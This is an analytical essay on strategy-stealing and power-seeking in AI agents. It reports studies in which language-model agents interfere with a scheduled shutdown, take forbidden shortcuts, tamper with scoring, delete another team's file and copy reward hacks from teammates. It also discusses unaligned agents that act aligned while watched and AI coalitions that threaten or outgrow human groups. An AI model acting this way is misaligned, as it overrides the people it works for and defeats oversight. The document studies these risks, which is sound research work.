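Hubinger made the idea more precise a year later in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*. He measures how well a system serves a goal by ranking all the actions it could take from best to worst for that goal, then finding the smallest fraction q such that a random pick from the top q does at least as well as the system. The system's optimisation power for the goal is −log₂ q, measured in bits. A system that does as well as a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024 actions has 10 bits, and one that matches a random pick from the best 1 in 8 has 3 bits. Because the measure uses rankings, its values are comparable between easy and hard goals.

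A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing, in Hubinger's sense, if the systems it produces have about the same number of bits of optimization power for every goal people might want to give them. He measures the variation across goals by the standard deviation. If a method gives 10 bits for making money and 3 bits for improving patients' health, the standard deviation is 3.5 bits, and the method is far from neutral between the two goals.

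This can cause trouble even if the AI sincerely tries to do what it is told. Hubinger imagines a powerful AI aligned with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other goals, he might give it a great deal of influence to make money without realising that those goals will lose out in the long run. Competition from companies with similar systems might also force him to give it that influence.

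Christiano had a similar worry about institutions. If large groups of people work together much better when they aim for measurable results, society may end up pursuing broader versions of those measures. He was less worried about this than about AI, because he thought institutions were still much weaker than the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any one person, but most of its influence goes to wages and dividends.

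Hubinger's point is about using one training method for many goals, while Christiano's is about different agents in one world. Hubinger wrote in the comments on his earlier post that the two points correspond if most early advanced AIs are alike, which he expected because copying a system is easier than designing a new one. The clinic and factory programs might then be copies of one system with different instructions, and the factory program would have the advantage if factories are easier to count than healthy patients.

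During accumulation, the same bias could make the paths *more* alike than the owners would want. A bank balance is easier to measure than flexible influence, which includes the owners' ability to change their minds and keep control of the program. An aligned program that is good only at the measurable part may accumulate money just as the factory program does and neglect the rest. A commenter asked Hubinger why people couldn't tell an AI not to push too hard on the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. That might prevent the imbalance, but the aligned program would have to hold back while it learned, unlike the factory program.

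### Which differences show early?

Two agents that differ only in what they want to build at the end will take the same early steps as long as the capital is general-purpose, but if they disagree about what should happen along the way, their steps can differ from the first period. Some early differences matter much less than others. Copying loss, the value an agent gives up by following another agent's steps, can measure how much a difference matters.

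| What the aligned program cares about | When its actions first differ | What it loses by copying the factory program at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Which building to put up at the end | The last period | Everything, if it builds a factory |
| Treating patients now | The first period | One period's treatment |
| Keeping its owners alive | When they first need protection | Possibly everything, if they die |
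| Avoiding large risks | The first gamble above its limit | 0.3 out of 1 for the gamble with a 50% risk |
| Obeying a shutdown request | The first request | Whatever obeying is worth to it |

Treating patients makes the programs' actions differ in every period, but the aligned program would lose little by copying the factory program for one period. A shutdown request may not come for years, and the programs could act identically until it does. If the aligned program copies the factory program when the request comes, it could lose most of what it values.

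It is harder to say when scruples make the paths differ, because an agent without any may still have good reasons to behave. Suppose the factory program could steal some capital. Its prospects are worth 1 if it succeeds, 0 if someone catches it and switches it off, and 0.95 if it keeps earning honestly. By the formula for risk, it steals only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. While its owners are watching closely, it will be as honest as the clinic program. Their paths start to differ once the factory program can steal safely, which probably happens late, when it is powerful enough that nobody can stop it.

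The strength of the aligned program's own scruples also affects when its path differs. Suppose its developers taught it to count each theft as a loss of 1,000 units of final equipment, and nobody would catch it stealing. In the 20-period plan, where capital doubles for 19 periods, a unit stolen at the start is worth 524,288 units at the end, so the program steals. It keeps stealing whenever it can through the tenth period, just as a program with no scruples would. It stops in the eleventh, when only nine doublings remain and a stolen unit would add just 512 units.

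Thorstad calls the general problem "rapid swamping," which occurs when an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disempowerment of humanity. A fixed penalty for theft can have the same weakness on a smaller scale. In a ten-period plan, no stolen unit could be worth more than 512, so the same program would never steal, and developers who tested it only on plans of that length would think it was honest.

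## What changes when both agents compete in one world?

So far, the clinic and factory programs have each acted alone in separate worlds. In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, any rival is likewise part of a fixed environment, but a real rival would respond to what the agent does.

Suppose a town has only enough customers for one medical supplier. A program that runs the only supplier gains 2 units of capital. If both programs open one, each loses 1. The table gives the clinic program's gain first and the factory program's second.

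| | Factory program opens | Factory program stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic program opens | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Clinic program stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

Alone in the town, either program would open a supplier, so a one-agent model shows complete overlap and no copying loss. When they share the town, they conflict because both want the same thing, and each program's best move is the opposite of the other's. If they can't communicate and both reason in the same way, each opens a supplier with probability 2/3, because opening and staying out are then equally good (2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0). They both open one 4/9 of the time, and neither gains anything on average.

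### A proof that doesn't reveal the winning moves

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where it refers to an argument about symmetric games. If the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won, the first player could mark any square, ignore that mark, and follow the same strategy as if she had moved second. If the strategy later called for the square she had already marked, she could mark any other free square, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. So no such strategy exists, and the first player can always at least draw.

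The mathematician John Nash used this argument in the 1940s to show that the first player can always win at hex, a board game that can't end in a draw. But the proof works by contradiction and doesn't show the first player which moves to make.

The argument also fails easily. In chess, a player sometimes has to make a move that weakens their position, so an extra move can hurt. In modern Go, the second player usually gets points as compensation, so the players don't start out equal.

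Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption takes its name and its appeal to symmetry from the strategy-stealing argument in game theory, but it concerns many parties acting at once, each of which can end up with more or less influence. He relied instead on a result by Jessica Taylor.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

Taylor's result in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* concerns games where each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a total of 1. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares, so a player's identity doesn't affect their share.

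Taylor proved that, for any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The coalition has to know the other players' policies, which may be randomized.

In the 99-to-1 case, k = 100. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 10 of 1,000 players and humans control the other 990. The humans divide their players into 99 groups of ten, and each group draws its ten actions from the same probability distribution as the AI, independently of the other groups. The rules treat all 100 groups alike, including the AI's, so each has the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so the AI's expected share is 1/100 and the humans' is 99/100.

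This is an average, so if the winner takes everything, the AI still has a 1% chance of getting it all. The humans don't need to know which actions the AI will draw, only the probabilities it uses. They also don't need to coordinate any better than the AI does, because each group of ten acts independently of the others.

Unlike the proof about hex, Taylor's proof specifies a strategy. The majority can use it only if it already knows the minority's policy and can carry out that policy itself. Wei Dai doubted that people could do this against a superhuman AI.

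A majority can't always do better than this guarantee. A commenter under Taylor's post pointed out that majorities can lose some symmetric games. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar to everyone in the smaller group. Two players who work together should choose different colours. If the other three split two and one, the pair gains 1 dollar, because one of them pays 2 and the other receives 3. If the other three all choose the same colour, the pair gains 3 dollars. The majority of three therefore always loses at least a dollar. If each player starts with a fifth of the total and each dollar counts as a tenth, the three get at most half, which is exactly what Taylor's theorem guarantees them with k = 2.

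Taylor thought the main difficulty in applying the theorem was that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances. An AI beside a copper deposit might open a mine, but a group by the sea can't usefully copy that. The "action" the group copies would have to be a general method for turning its own situation into a plan. Taylor did not know how to extract such a method from another agent's policy.

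### Where the symmetry fails

Two agents can be equally wealthy and still have different opportunities. Suppose an unaligned AI's 1% of the world's resources is the only factory that makes a certain chip, while each of the 99 human groups owns farmland worth the same amount. The AI can refuse to sell chips to its rivals. A human group can't get the same leverage by withholding food, because other farmers would sell food to the AI. Timing can also break the symmetry. If the factory program buys the last vacant plot, the clinic program can't buy it a day later.

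Taylor's theorem also assumes that the total is always 1, so nobody can destroy anything. Without that assumption, threats matter. Christiano gave the example of a world that is 99% X and 1% Y, where one side can make threats that the other can't.

Suppose the X side has 99 units and the Y side has 1. The Y side can destroy 20 of the X side's units by using up half a unit of its own, leaving them with 79 and 0.5. They could avoid this combined loss of 20.5 units by agreeing on a transfer. If they split the 20.5 units saved equally, the X side ends up with 89.25 units and the Y side with 10.75. The Y side has increased its share more than tenfold without producing anything. The X side can't gain much by making a similar threat, because the Y side has only one unit to lose.

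The threat works only if the X side believes it. Once the X side has refused the demand, the Y side loses half a unit and gains nothing by carrying out the threat. The Y side therefore benefits from being able to commit in advance to carrying it out, and the X side benefits from being known never to give in.

Christiano also thought that agents with explicit goals might find it easier to work together. Two AIs that can write down exactly what they value could agree on a compromise between their goals and then act as a single agent. People who want flexible influence haven't decided how they will use it, so they need a way to govern what they jointly own.

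This could matter a lot if large coalitions grow faster. Suppose unaligned AIs pool their 1% of the world's resources and double them every year, while human groups work separately and increase theirs by half each year. After ten years, the AIs would have about 15% of the total. Christiano thought people had reasonable solutions, such as dividing the proceeds of a joint project fairly and negotiating later about how to use them. They could also hold a lottery to concentrate influence in fewer hands.

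Even if each of the 99 groups had an AI perfectly aligned with it, the groups could still waste resources competing with one another. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) studies people who delegate decisions to machines that interact with one another. It distinguishes problems of control, where a machine doesn't act as its own user would prefer, from problems of cooperation, where the machines fail to work well together.

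### Stopping a rival without copying it

Christiano replies to several of these problems by arguing that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it. If humans control 99% of the world's resources, they could refuse to trade with an unaligned AI or shut it down.

Another of Taylor's theorems shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose every player names a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the players who named the most popular number divide the total equally. A coalition with more than half the players can choose a number at random and have all its members name it. Anyone outside the coalition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the same number and so sharing the total, which means the coalition expects at least 99.9% of it.

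But the coalition has to keep its number secret. Taylor noted that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. If the minority learns the number, it can name it too and take an equal share. Copying the AI doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on a secret shared by the whole majority.

The majority also has to share the burden of stopping the AI. Suppose the AI expects to get 1 unit out of 100, and stopping it would use up 0.5 units and free that unit for the 99 human groups. If they share the burden equally, each gives up about 0.005 units and gains about 0.01. But a group that acts alone gives up 0.5 units for the same gain of 0.01, so each group would rather wait for others to act. The AI may therefore keep growing, even though every group would be better off if they stopped it together.

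If the groups do cooperate, the aligned and unaligned agents will take few of the same actions. The aligned agents might spend their capital on inspections and security while the unaligned agent spends its own on hiding. Humans would keep their influence despite this difference.

Dai argued that the word "assumption" in "strategy-stealing assumption" is misleading, because people have to work to make it true. If that is too hard, he wrote, it would make more sense to try coordinating governments to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or to gain a big enough advantage to prevent them directly. Christiano replied that he meant it as something to assume within an argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the goal of making it true.

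### Does one agent's power reduce another's?

Turner and colleagues define POWER as the average value an agent can obtain over many goals. This measure needs a new definition when other agents are present. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project supervised by Turner, considers games where each player receives a random goal and then all players act at the same time. A player's POWER is the most it could expect to get, averaged over its possible goals, if it chose the best action for each goal while the other players kept their current strategies.

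Stavrianos then looked at constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. He proved that

POWER₁ + POWER₂ + … + POWERₙ ≥ c

The two sides are equal exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing strategy alone. This follows because the players' expected payoffs add up to c, and each player's POWER is at least its expected payoff, with equality only if it is already playing its best strategy.

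Suppose two players play rock, paper, scissors for a prize of 1 and split it if they draw. If both always play rock, each gets 1/2 but could get 1 by switching to paper, so their POWER adds up to 2. If one of them chooses at random instead, the other can expect no more than 1/2, and the total falls to 1.5. If both choose at random, it falls to 1. A player who improves their strategy takes away the other player's chance to exploit their mistakes, but doesn't gain any POWER in this sense.

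Stavrianos suggested that this is part of a more general principle, "power-scarcity", in which one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's. One commenter found the theorem obvious, since playing better in such a game always leaves the others with less. Turner answered that the result had surprised him because he had at first expected the total to be constant.

The theorem covers only games where the players' interests are completely opposed. Turner acknowledged that it also leaves out the power that comes from committing first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who is sure the other will tear off their own steering wheel has to swerve. Likewise, in the town with room for one medical supplier, if the factory program visibly commits to opening one, the clinic program does best to stay out.

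When agents don't have opposing interests, they can all be powerful at once. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone suggested different toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, because each could get any toppings they asked for.

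Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, because one agent can get its way only if the others can't prevent it. For example, two people choosing toppings for a shared pizza can both have the power to decide only if each is willing to give way to the other. If they insist on different toppings, they can't both get what they want. An aligned AI that defers to its owners can therefore gain power without taking any from them, but the owners can't rely on an unaligned AI to give way once it has enough power to refuse.

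Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave agents goals explicitly about a human player's power, measured as "empowerment", or how much the player could influence what happened next. Agents that minimised the player's empowerment became adversaries, while agents that maximised it were helpful. The experiments don't show whether an agent with an unrelated goal would take power from people as a side effect.

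### A human and an AI in a maze

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo tested this with simulated agents in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022). They placed a "human" agent and an "AI" agent in a maze with 31 open squares, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 pairs of positions. They drew the two agents' rewards independently, so one agent's goal gave no information about the other's.

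Harris and Suo first trained the human agent in a fixed environment, then froze its policy and trained the AI agent to do as well as possible against it. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated each agent's average POWER for every pair of positions. They trained the human agent first because they expected a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that people would seem to be standing still.

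The human agent tended to have less POWER where the AI agent had more. The table shows the correlation between the two, which would be 0 if they were unrelated and −1 if they were exact opposites.

| How far ahead the agents plan | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

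Even when the agents could pass through each other, the human agent had less POWER if the AI agent stood at a junction, where it had more ways to move. In one position, the human agent's POWER was 0.680 with the AI agent in a corridor beside it and 0.653 with the AI agent at a junction. When the agents couldn't share a square, the human agent's POWER fell to 0.640 with the AI agent in the corridor, where it blocked the human agent's way, and to 0.651 with the AI agent at the junction.

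Preventing the agents from sharing a square had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so they shared a reason to keep apart, and the correlation became less negative. Far-sighted agents' interests conflicted more. The AI agent had the most POWER when it was close enough to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. As Harris and Suo increased the discount factor, signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9.

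The relationship also depends on how similar the goals are. In earlier experiments on a grid of nine squares, agents with identical goals had identical POWER everywhere, while the POWER of agents with unrelated goals had a correlation of about −0.5. That correlation rose to zero when the correlation between the agents' rewards was about 0.2, although this figure depends on how the experimenters mixed identical and unrelated goals. A modest amount of alignment therefore removed the overall conflict on that grid, but the agents could still disagree about particular positions.

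The set-up accounts for some of the conflict. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so the human agent has random preferences about the AI agent's position as well as its own. An AI agent with more ways to move can more easily reach pairs of positions that it likes and the human agent doesn't. Two real companies, by contrast, might not care where each other's offices are. The human agent also never adapts to the AI agent, whereas a person who had once been trapped in the corridor would probably learn to avoid it.

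## What do tests of trained AI systems show?

Harris and Suo set the rewards for each agent in their maze, so they knew exactly what each agent's goal was. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text, and nobody can look up its goals in the same way. Researchers can instead give it a goal in its instructions and record what it does.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

To measure strategy overlap directly, researchers could have one language model run the same simulated business twice. They would tell it to build a clinic for owners who might still change their minds in one run, and to build as many factories as possible in the other. Each run would have to last long enough for the model to accumulate something, probably hundreds of steps. The researchers would also need pairs of runs with the same goal for comparison, since even those would differ somewhat because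 language models choose their words partly at random.

*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) offers a way to compare the recordings. It describes an agent by the probability π(a | h) that it takes action a after a history h of observations and actions. The history leaves out the agent's private instructions, so one model with two assigned goals counts as two agents. If both work in the same environment, the environment's own probabilities cancel when we compare how likely each agent was to produce a given path τ:

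log [P₁(τ)/P₂(τ)] = Σₜ log [π₁(aₜ | hₜ)/π₂(aₜ | hₜ)]

A step that both agents are equally likely to take adds nothing to this sum. Suppose the clinic and factory programs are equally likely to reinvest in each of the first 19 periods. In the twentieth, the clinic program buys medical equipment with probability 0.9 and the factory program with probability 0.1. For a path that ends with this purchase, the sum stays at 0 for 19 periods and then rises to log 9, or about 2.2.

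The sum shows when two agents start to act differently but not how much the difference matters. To estimate copying loss, researchers could let the factory program run the business for k steps, hand its account to the clinic program, and measure how much less the clinic program achieves than when it runs the business from the start.

No published study seems to have compared how agents assigned two different goals accumulate resources from start to finish. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares the tools that language models use on the same task. It uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tools two sets share divided by the number found in at least one of them. This measure ignores the order in which tools are used, so a program that converts half its capital in the first period and the rest in the last would count as a perfect match for one that converts everything in the last.

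In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to reach a goal square in a maze. Two routes were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The paths in these runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 65.6% to paths through the same maze without the key, with wide variation between pairs. The assigned goal was the same in both cases, so some of the difference came from the key and some probably came from chance.

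In another maze, the model always fetched a key it needed to open a door. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. A model that picks up a useful-looking item may therefore be acting partly out of habit, so a test of overlap would have to check whether it stops doing so when the item has no use.

### Power in text games

The best-known early test of power-seeking in trained agents is MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. Each game is a story in which the player repeatedly chooses what to do next. The games contain more than 572,000 scenarios, with labels that record whether an action involves behavior such as deception, killing or gaining power. The power score adds up four kinds of influence that the player has during a playthrough: physical energy, money, effects on other characters' well-being,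 and social influence.

Pan and colleagues trained some agents only to score points and also gave others an "artificial conscience", a second model that penalised harmful choices during training. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, the agents trained without the conscience achieved their goals best but also behaved unethically most often.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the games, training a separate agent for each. They also tried a method that adjusts the trained agent's choices while it plays, without retraining it. The table gives the average share of available points each agent won and its power score, on a scale where an agent that chooses at random gets 100.

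| Agent | Points won | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 163.7 |
| Trained for points with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106.3 |
| Trained for points, with choices adjusted during play | 15.6% | 96.4 |
| Language model (Llama 2 7B) without game training | 12.8% | 101.0 |

The artificial conscience lowered the agent's score by about 7% but reduced its power advantage over the random agent by about 90%. Two agents pursuing points in these games could therefore score almost equally well while gaining very different amounts of power.

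This comparison is limited as evidence about how an aligned agent would differ from an unaligned one. The artificial conscience penalised power-seeking itself, so a lower power score shows that the penalty worked rather than how much power an agent would gather if it cared about people and could decide whether power would help them. The score is also a total for a playthrough, so two agents could get the same score by making entirely different choices.

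Steering changed the kinds of wrongdoing as well as the amount. Mujtaba and colleagues found that when agents killed and physically harmed others less, they tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offered deception and spying as milder alternatives. When the researchers instead adjusted the choices of agents trained with an artificial conscience to encourage harmful behaviour, some kinds of harm rose almost to the level of the agents trained only for points.

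### What language models write about shutdown and control

InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025) tests a language model on 76 written scenarios. Another language model judges whether each answer supports behaviour associated with instrumental convergence, such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding what it is doing.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested how far a short addition to the instructions could change the results. One addition told the model to put finishing its objective first and preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent and accept human overrides. For the instruction-following version of Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the judge flagged 81.7% of answers with the first addition and 2.8% with the second. For the version not yet trained to follow instructions, the rates were 60.0% and 25.4%.

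The effect across the 76 scenarios is far too large to be due to chance, but Hoscilowicz compared the two additions only with each other, so the results don't show how the model behaves without either. Some of the improvement came from refusals, which rose from 12.7% to 19.7% in the instruction-following model.

Training can also raise or lower the rate. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* applied InstrumentalEval to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved over the course of its training. The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after it had learned from preferences between answers. The model then went through reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. The rate peaked at 46.1% at step 200 of this stage and fell to 11.8% in the final version. The 46.1% figure is uncertain because a second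 judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that step, compared with 88% for the final version.

These results give a rough measure of how much two versions overlap. The judge flagged instrumental behaviour in 19 of the 76 scenarios for the version trained on example answers and in 17 for the version from step 800, but only seven scenarios were flagged for both. Two unrelated lists of those lengths would share about four. Each version always picked its most likely next word, so random word choice doesn't explain the difference, although inconsistent judging may explain part of it. Two systems can therefore show instrumental behaviour at nearly equal rates and still behave differently in most of the situations that produce it.

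InstrumentalEval also measures only what a model writes in a single answer, not its actions over many steps. Other tests can make power-seeking almost automatic through the goals they assign. *SchemeArena* (2026) gives models a long-term goal alongside an immediate task, and the types of long-term goal include acquiring resources, gaining influence and keeping options open. A model that acquires resources when told to is pursuing its assigned goal. Evidence of convergence would have to come from goals that don't mention resources, such as running a clinic or making steel.

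### Agents with ordinary jobs

Tests that give models real tools and ordinary work have found much lower rates. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer, with jobs such as setting up user accounts. Each run had ten jobs in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per job. In some conditions, the instructions included a warning that a low pass rate would lead to the model's termination, or that someone would review its work for shortcuts. Across 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, their method detected it every time, so missed obvious cases don't explain the low rates.

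Azarm and colleagues count acquiring resources as power-seeking only if it goes beyond what the task requires. This rule is sensible for judging a system administrator, but it would exclude most of the overlap between the clinic and factory programs, which both reinvest their capital because their tasks require it.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested more directly whether models act for instrumental reasons. They gave ten models seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did.

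The experiment changed one feature of the tasks at a time, with 210 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Same, but the task is described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

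The fall from 17 runs to one is the best evidence in these studies that usefulness affects what models do. If habit alone explained the shortcuts, the models should have kept taking them when they no longer helped. The models were also far more likely to break a rule when they had no other way to finish, although they still broke no rule in 173 of the 210 runs with a blocked route.

Records of individual runs suggest that models can act alike at first and diverge late. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed 83 of the shortcuts by reading what the models had done, and in 74 of these the model had tried the approved route first. In one task, GLM-5.1 made the permitted savings, was still 500 credits short, and took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 also faced a blocked route in that task, but it reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Someone who watched only the approved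 steps would have had little reason to expect different endings. But both models had the same assigned goal, so the difference came from what each was willing to do to achieve it.

Simple changes to the task also affected what the models did after the split. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4 of 18.

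### Same task, different means

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a much wider range of conduct. The security company Gray Swan launched this public record of safety tests in December 2026, and one of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces the same 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. One agent, assigned to free space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

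The cheating rate was lowest for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8% of runs, and highest for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. However we pair each run of one model with a run of the other, at least 62% of the pairs will contain one run with cheating and one without. The developer doesn't predict a model's rate very well. For example, Gray Swan reports 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

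Models assigned the same task used very different means. These results support Thorstad's point that knowing what would help an agent reach a goal isn't enough to predict what it will do. They can't show how much the accumulation paths of two agents with different goals would overlap, because the test doesn't vary the goal in that way.

Cheating is also a poor measure of whether an agent accumulates resources. An agent that tampers with its score gains no money or computing power for later use. The agent that deleted the file freed some space, but only to finish that job. An agent could also build up capital for years without cheating.

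Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that describing a task as critical did not change how often their models took shortcuts, but blocking the approved route had a large effect. These results suggest that the stakes may matter less than the opportunity. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such a model is a warning about settings where more is at stake, which is still a reasonable worry about the model's honesty.

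Agents can also come to behave alike by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat pass the check, 94% cheated too, including many that rarely cheated when they worked alone. When these agents moved to a new problem where they could not see teammates' work, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a teammate's work. An aligned and an unaligned agent working side by side might therefore use the same means because one had seen the other succeed with them, so a test of convergence would have to keep the two apart.

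### Can short tests predict long plans?

Giving a model a goal in its instructions changes what it is trying to do, but most of what shapes its behaviour stays the same. The clinic and factory versions of one model would share the same knowledge, habits and training in how to treat people, so they might follow nearly identical paths, even if an agent trained from the start to value only factories would act quite differently. Turner's distinction between rewards and goals applies to instructions too, because a model can follow an instruction for a while without having it as its final goal.

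Small changes in wording can also affect an agent's behavior as much as the assigned goal does. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. If an experimenter described the clinic run as a serious job and the factory run as a game, that wording alone could make the agent behave differently in the two runs.

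Using models from different companies would reduce the problem of shared habits but not remove it, because developers train them on much of the same public text, including business advice and stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. If ten models all save money before spending it, that is weaker evidence of convergence than if each had worked out the plan independently. Researchers could partly check whether the models are repeating advice by changing the rules of the simulated business so that the familiar plan fails. If the models still save when money loses half its value every period, they probably are.

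The length of the tests is harder to correct for, because a short test can make overlap look too high or too low. If a specialised business grows faster than general capital, two programs would agree almost completely in an eight-period test but act differently from the start of a 20-period plan. If all capital is general-purpose, a short test makes overlap look too low, because the programs differ in only one period, which is half of a two-period test but 1% of a 100-period plan.

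Even the longest run in SysAdmin, which has at most 250 turns, consists of separate jobs, and the model has no long-term project of its own to build up between them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise note that their tasks have short horizons, no long-running memory and no irreversible effects outside the test. An agent in such a test therefore has little reason to accumulate anything, whatever its goal.

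An unaligned agent that expected more freedom later would also have a reason to behave well during the test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts that a model suspected a test, but they couldn't detect suspicions a model didn't express. If the unaligned agent copied an aligned one for as long as people were watching, the overlap in the recordings would be real, and a longer test under the same supervision might just record more of it.
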